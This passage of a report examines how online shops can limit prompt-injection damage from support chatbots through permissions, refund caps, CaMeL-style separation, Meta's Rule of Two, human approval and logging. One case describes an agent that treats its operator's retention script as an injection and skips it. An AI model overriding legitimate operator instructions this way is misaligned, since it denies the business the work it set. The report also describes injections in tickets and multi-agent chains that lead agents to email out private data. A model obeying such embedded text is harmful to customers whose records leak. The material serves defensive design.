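The number of published flaws is a poor measure of the danger because it mostly reflects how much researchers have searched. They pick well-known products, often ones whose makers pay rewards for finding flaws or whose customers might buy protection from the researchers' employer. When more firms search, the count rises even if no criminal has done anything. A flaw in Salesforce's software is counted once, whether it exposed ten companies or ten thousand. The count also leaves out flaws in products from small chatbot makers that nobody has examined.

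Bug reports also don't give a success rate. A firm that announces a successful injection rarely says how many attempts it made first, so one success could have come from three attempts or three thousand.

Counting known victims has the opposite weakness, because a theft becomes public only if somebody notices it, works out the cause and tells others:

public cases = attempts × success rate × share noticed × share made public.

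An outsider who sees one public case of theft from a support desk can't tell whether there was one theft that year or 100. As an invented example, suppose attackers made 10,000 attempts on support desks in a year and 1% succeeded. If companies noticed 5% of those 100 thefts and made a fifth of the ones they noticed public, there would be one public case. There would also be one public case if attackers made only 100 attempts, 1% succeeded, and companies noticed and reported every theft.

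Companies probably notice only a small share of the attacks that leak data. Many attacks in the competition left no trace in the agent's reply, and most of the website chatbots that Kaya and colleagues examined don't show their owners which stored text was used to produce an answer. A breach notice may also include the number of people affected but not the attack method.

Theft of money or accounts is harder to hide than the copying of tickets. Account owners complain when they are locked out, and fraudulent refunds eventually show up in the books. The lack of public cases is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has used prompt injection to take refunds on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that nobody has quietly copied customers' tickets.

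## Which measures limit the damage, and what do they cost?

Training and input filters make a model harder to mislead, so a smaller share of attacks succeed. Permissions, spending caps and approval steps limit what a misled model can do, which reduces the loss when an attack succeeds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes filtering text without limiting authority as treating the symptom. This somewhat understates the value of filters, which are cheap and stop many attacks, but a shop that can afford only one kind of measure should choose limits on what the model can do.

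### Training, warnings and filters

Model makers train models to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested two such training methods on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, using AgentDojo, a standard benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and Slack tasks. The attack success rate fell from 15.5% to 3.4% with one method and 1.5% with the other, but the trained models also completed significantly fewer ordinary tasks. A shop that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't retrain it this way, so it depends on the maker's training.

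That training now works well against crude attempts. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a ticket to an airline's support agent contained an open instruction to pay out a travel credit. Recent models paid it in none of 144 attempts, including 24 in which the agent had no rule against following instructions in tickets. The test used one fixed and rather obvious text, so the result is only weak evidence of how models would handle a skilled attacker.

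A model that guards against prompt injection can also reject legitimate instructions from the company that runs it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a support agent whose instructions told it to go through a retention script before refunding a customer. The agent took the wording for prompt injection and skipped the script. It still followed its $500 refund limit and passed an $899 refund to the billing staff.

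Developers can also add warnings to the prompt, mark outside text as data (spotlighting) or have a second model screen it. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested these measures on two small open models in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. A warning alone cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 67% to 65% on the smaller model and from 86% to 55% on the larger one. Spotlighting with a detector cut it to 12% on the smaller model and 0% on the larger one.

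The attacks in that test were fixed in advance. Attackers who adapt to a specific filter have got past many published ones, including some that had looked nearly perfect. Filters also block some legitimate messages and slow the chatbot slightly. In Li and colleagues' test, one of the faster filters increased the average time per task from 6.3 to 9.5 seconds, a delay most customers would tolerate.

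### Permissions and identity checks outside the model

The most useful change for a customer chatbot is to run its ticket search with the signed-in customer's permissions, so that the database returns only that customer's tickets, whatever query the model sends.

Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* similarly tells developers to require a verified customer identity for private actions and use it to limit all the data the action touches. Possible checks include a one-time password, or an email address plus a private detail. The second is weaker because a detail such as an order number may be printed on a parcel. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, so a company must also verify whom the agent is acting for.

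These checks stop one customer's session from opening another customer's records. They don't stop someone who has taken over Dana's mailbox, or keep Dana from lying about her kettle. The main burden falls on customers who have to sign in, especially those who bought as guests or have lost access to their accounts, who may need help from a human agent.

Read-only access is another simple limit. An assistant that can't write to the database can't change an address or issue a refund, even if an attacker misleads it, but it can still reveal what it reads. The shop also loses much of the automation it wanted, because an employee has to make every change the assistant suggests.

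#### Checking the details of each action

Where the chatbot does need to act, ordinary code can inspect each tool call before it runs. A list of permitted tools isn't enough, because if the chatbot may issue refunds, an attacker can change the amount or the recipient.

Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much the details matter. They built four such checks and ran 33 working attack variants against each:

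| What the code checks | Variants it let through |
|---|---|
| Only whether the tool is on the permitted list | 27 |
| The inputs, with simple rules | 18 |
| The inputs, with carefully written rules | 6 |
| Whether this task needs this action with these inputs, and where confidential data is going | 1 |

With the strictest check behind them, the two real models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the code allowed it in only 1.3% and 7.7%. The detector did better on the larger model, at 0%, so limits don't always outperform detection on fixed attacks. The advantage of limits is that rewording an attack doesn't help if the action breaks the rules.

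Someone has to write those rules, and a shop should expect to find gaps in its first version. *NEXUS* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against nine fixed rules on matters such as permissions and irreversible steps, started with six. Its developers later added three, including one for privileged operations triggered by outside text.

*From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) proposes a check of this kind for customer service and argues that an adversary whose request meets the safe conditions "is not attacking at all". This is true of unauthorised tool calls but not always of refunds, because a customer who falsely reports a cracked lid may meet every condition in the code.

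#### Caps on refunds

Refund limits enforced in code reduce losses from lies as well as from injections. The code can reject any refund that exceeds what the customer paid, is the second for the same order, or goes anywhere except the original card. The last rule removes most of the profit, since a dishonest customer gets free goods instead of cash in an account they choose.

If a shop caps total refunds at 20 a day, an attacker who obtains 20 early in the day leaves none for honest customers. The shop can set a separate limit for each customer and send any refund above the daily cap to an employee instead of refusing it.

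#### Links and recipients

To keep a misled model from sending data out, the shop can restrict where the model's output goes. The simplest rule for email is to let the chatbot write only to the address already on the customer's record and to block it from changing that address. For web links, the shop can display replies as plain text or allow only links to approved addresses, as Salesforce does with its trusted-address list.

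Someone has to keep such a list up to date, and the restriction doesn't limit the content of permitted messages. The chatbot could still send Dana a false promise, or another customer's details if its search can access them.

### The furniture shop in the design-patterns paper

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that give up some flexibility to achieve this, and applies them to ten examples, including a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders.

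The paper begins with a basic version that uses a classifier to reject questions unrelated to furniture. The classifier wrongly rejects a few relevant questions. It also accepts or rejects each message as a whole, so an unrelated request can get through alongside a relevant one.

A stricter version uses the *action-selector* pattern. Developers write a list of acceptable requests, and software compares each incoming message with the list. If the message is similar enough to a listed request, the system carries out that request and sends the result to the customer. The model can't trigger any other action, but the chatbot also turns away harmless requests that the developers didn't anticipate. For example, it might be able to order Dana a new kettle but not a replacement lid.

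The third version, *context minimisation*, lets a model write the reply but removes the customer's message first. The model receives only the cleaned-up request and its result, so Dana's wording can't make it add a malicious link or offer a discount. The reply also can't address anything else she mentioned. Her original message still determines which request the system runs, so permissions have to limit what the system can run.

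The researchers recommend authenticating customers or restricting each session to the customer's own data. They treat attacks in the customer's own message as the main risk and consider keeping the chatbot on topic the largest problem. These priorities are reasonable for the chatbot they assume, which looks up general answers in the company's own material, excluding product reviews. They don't suit a chatbot that searches old tickets, because strangers have written much of that text and an off-topic reply is the shop's least serious problem.

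The paper also describes *map-reduce*, a pattern that suits a supervisor asking why so many lids arrive cracked. A separate run of the model reads each ticket and may return only a fixed kind of answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code then counts the answers. If 300 tickets mention kettles and one contains an injection, the attacker can change only one answer. The shop pays for 300 runs of the model, and the supervisor gets a count but no explanation.

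### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

When an assistant has to do more than count, the shop can divide the work between two models. In the *dual LLM* pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

Debenedetti and colleagues developed this into a full system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant to tell Dana when her new kettle will arrive.

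1. The privileged model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program: fetch Dana's ticket, get the order number from it, look up the delivery date and send the date to Dana.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and gives the ticket to the quarantined model, which returns an order number. The privileged model never sees this number, only a name that stands for it.
3. The software attaches tags to each value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags record where the value came from and who may read it.
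4. Before each tool call, a fixed rule checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

An injection in the ticket can't add a refund, because the program has no refund step. It could make the quarantined model return another customer's order number. The software would then look up that customer's delivery date, but the tag would show that Dana may not read it, so the rule would block sending it.

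The tags are essential here. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example without them, in which two models are separated but the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply and the program sends it. It also shows that tags which follow only the data can miss a leak. If a program sends one fixed message when a private answer is yes and another when it is no, the message reveals the answer even though it contains no private text.

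#### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its protection in place, against 84% for an undefended system, according to Aljumaily and colleagues. It therefore lost about one in twelve of the tasks that the agent could otherwise do. Tests in 2026 found much higher costs with other models:

- Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. Without any attack, though, the agents completed 24.9% of tasks, compared with 59.4% undefended, often because the model couldn't write a program that ran. CaMeL also processed more than three times as much text per task.
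- With the larger model Qwen3-max, Li and colleagues recorded no successful attacks, but task completion fell by 23.2 percentage points. The average task took 81.7 seconds instead of 6.3.

Both papers propose rival designs, so their authors had some reason to emphasize CaMeL's drawbacks. Still, a wait of over a minute would annoy a customer in live chat, though it would matter much less for tickets that the shop processes overnight.

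CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, needs less computing power. The model must commit to its changes before it reads any outside text, and ordinary code allows a change only if the user stated the recipient, the amount and similar details. If an employee types "refund Dana £35", the refund goes through, but "deal with this ticket" leads to a request for confirmation because the amount appears only in the ticket. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, so CapLite does not recover much of the lost usefulness. It also does not check the text of outgoing messages.

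*Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a looser separation, in which one agent reads the untrusted material and passes short, bounded hints to a second agent that acts. A hint can carry more useful detail than a yes or no, but it presumably also gives an attacker more influence over the second agent.

#### Where the separation breaks down

CaMeL and CapLite treat the user's request as trusted. That is reasonable when an employee uses the staff assistant, but a customer chatbot takes requests from strangers. If Dana demands a refund she isn't owed, a chatbot built on either design will try to give it to her, so the shop still needs its permissions and caps.

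Passing tasks between agents creates another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An injection in the database then made the third agent email the applicants' details to an outside address.

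Sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, with the tags intact, fixed this. In tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 0.0% with the separate channels. The fix made the agents less useful, though only modestly so for the strongest models. A shop that buys its chatbot and its refund agent from different suppliers would need both products to support the same channels.

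### Meta's Rule of Two

Most shops won't build a system like CaMeL. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for a planned agent. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

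An agent that needs all three should act only with human approval or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful changes that don't send data out, such as a false refund.

It leaves a support desk few options. The shop can't drop untrustworthy input, because customers write the tickets. Dropping private data would return the shop to setting A, a chatbot that only reads help pages. The remaining option is to drop the third property by letting the assistant draft replies and suggest refunds while an employee or ordinary code decides whether they go ahead.

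The rule can miss risks when agents work together. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team of agents that registers payees and makes payments. An agent can satisfy the rule when checked alone and still receive untrusted text and private data from other agents. The paper therefore traces where text can travel and flags any agent that can make changes and can be reached by both kinds of text. In the repaired team, models receive only parsed fields from a sender's message. The shop could likewise send its refund agent only an order number and an amount, without the ticket's text.

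Meta says that following the rule isn't enough on its own, and mentions that a user may blindly confirm a warning. That is a serious weakness because the rule so often relies on human approval.

### When a person has to confirm

In April 2026, Capsule showed that Salesforce's agents could email sales leads to an outsider. Salesforce responded by requiring a person to confirm an agent's email actions by default, according to Claw Times. An attack that relies on email therefore has to get past an employee as well as the model.

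The default may not cover actions that a company has built itself. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* says these can still send email without confirmation unless the company turns confirmation on for each one. Adversa sells AI security, but an administrator can easily check this claim. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* says that customers are responsible for configuring agents securely.

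Approval also takes time. If the shop's agent writes 300 emails a day and an employee spends two minutes checking each, the checks take ten hours a day. At 20 seconds each, they would take 100 minutes, and most managers would probably settle for something closer to 20 seconds.

#### Tired reviewers

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. The best measurement comes from a programming study, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

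An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making that check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than an employee handling real customers' data. Even if support staff caught three times as many dangerous requests as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

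People pay attention to some approval requests. Anthropic's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This suggests asking employees for approval less often, and about decisions they can understand.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use fixed checks to reduce how often a person must approve an agent's actions. Their software tracks which data is untrusted and asks for approval only when it can't show that an action is safe. With one model, approvals across the benchmark fell from about 48 to 19, while the share of tasks completed stayed similar. They also let a user approve a whole document once instead of approving every action based on it. That saves time with a colleague's to-do list, but it would be a mistake with a stranger's ticket, because the approval would cover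 any instructions hidden in it.

A misled agent can also request approval repeatedly. If an employee misses 10% of bad requests, the chance of approving at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the software rejects every request after the third, the chance falls to 27%. Aljumaily and colleagues propose such a limit but have tested it only in simulation. The limit would occasionally block a legitimate task that needs a fourth approval.

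#### Reviewers who see only a summary

An attentive employee can't catch what the screen doesn't show. A window that says "send delivery update to customer" may hide the address or a list of other people's orders further down. Supabase tells developers to make sure all the content is within the visible area, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that invisible characters can leak data.

Ordinary code should therefore build the approval window from the action, with no summary written by the model. The window should show the recipient, message and amount in full, with invisible characters removed. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from as well. A note such as "This refund was requested in a customer's ticket" would help an employee more than a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

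### Logging and reversal

A log doesn't prevent an attack, but without one the shop may never learn what happened. The log should record the texts the model received and every tool call, including whose login it used and who approved it. Atlassian advises customers who connect AI agents to their data to log all of the agents' actions and watch for anything unusual.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds a "read-back" for actions with serious effects. After a refund, for example, software looks up the payment and compares it with what the employee approved. The paper also recommends repeating injection tests whenever the company changes a prompt, a filter or a tool, because any of these changes can reintroduce a vulnerability.

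Logs take up storage and staff time, and they create another copy of customers' data to protect. Outsiders shouldn't see the details of refused actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that even a refused request can reveal private data if the attacker can read its contents, but that showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

An action is easiest to reverse before it takes full effect. The shop could hold refunds for a day, though honest customers would then wait a day longer for their money. It could also keep the old address when someone changes it, and send a notice of the change there. Delaying emails would help too, but nobody can recall an email once it is sent.

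### What remains in setting D

In setting D, the shop's chatbot could search all 200,000 tickets through a service account and issue 20 refunds a day of up to £100 each. The shop could now split it in two. The customer chatbot would search with the customer's own permissions and issue small refunds. The staff assistant would read tickets and write drafts but could not send or change anything.

Suppose the shop also lowers the automatic refund limit to £30, pays only to the original card and allows each customer one automatic refund a month. Employees decide on all other refunds. For questions about the whole archive, the search leaves out names and contact details, and the database releases at most 500 tickets an hour. When the assistant drafts a reply to a customer, it can search only that customer's tickets.

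| Risk | Before | After | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone misleads the customer chatbot into revealing tickets | 200,000 records | About 4, if an outsider gets into a customer's session or account | Customers must sign in |
| Someone obtains false refunds | £2,000 a day | £600 a day, spread over at least 20 customers' accounts | Staff handle larger and repeated refunds |
| A ticket misleads the staff assistant into sending out data | 200,000 records | Other customers' data only if an employee copies it from an archive search into a message | Staff check and send every reply |
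| A thief steals the login for the archive search | 200,000 records almost at once | 500 an hour, or about 17 days for the whole archive | Large analyses take longer |

These figures depend on the code working as intended and on the database enforcing the hourly limit, since a thief with the login could bypass a limit in the chatbot's software. Removing names from the search results won't remove a phone number that a customer typed into a complaint.

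Most of the £600 would probably go to people who lie about small purchases, a loss that shops already had with human staff. If that is still too much, the shop can lower the limit again and pay employees to read more tickets. A hostile ticket could still distort a draft or a summary without breaking any of these rules. The supervisor might then blame the courier for the cracked lids and switch to a worse one.
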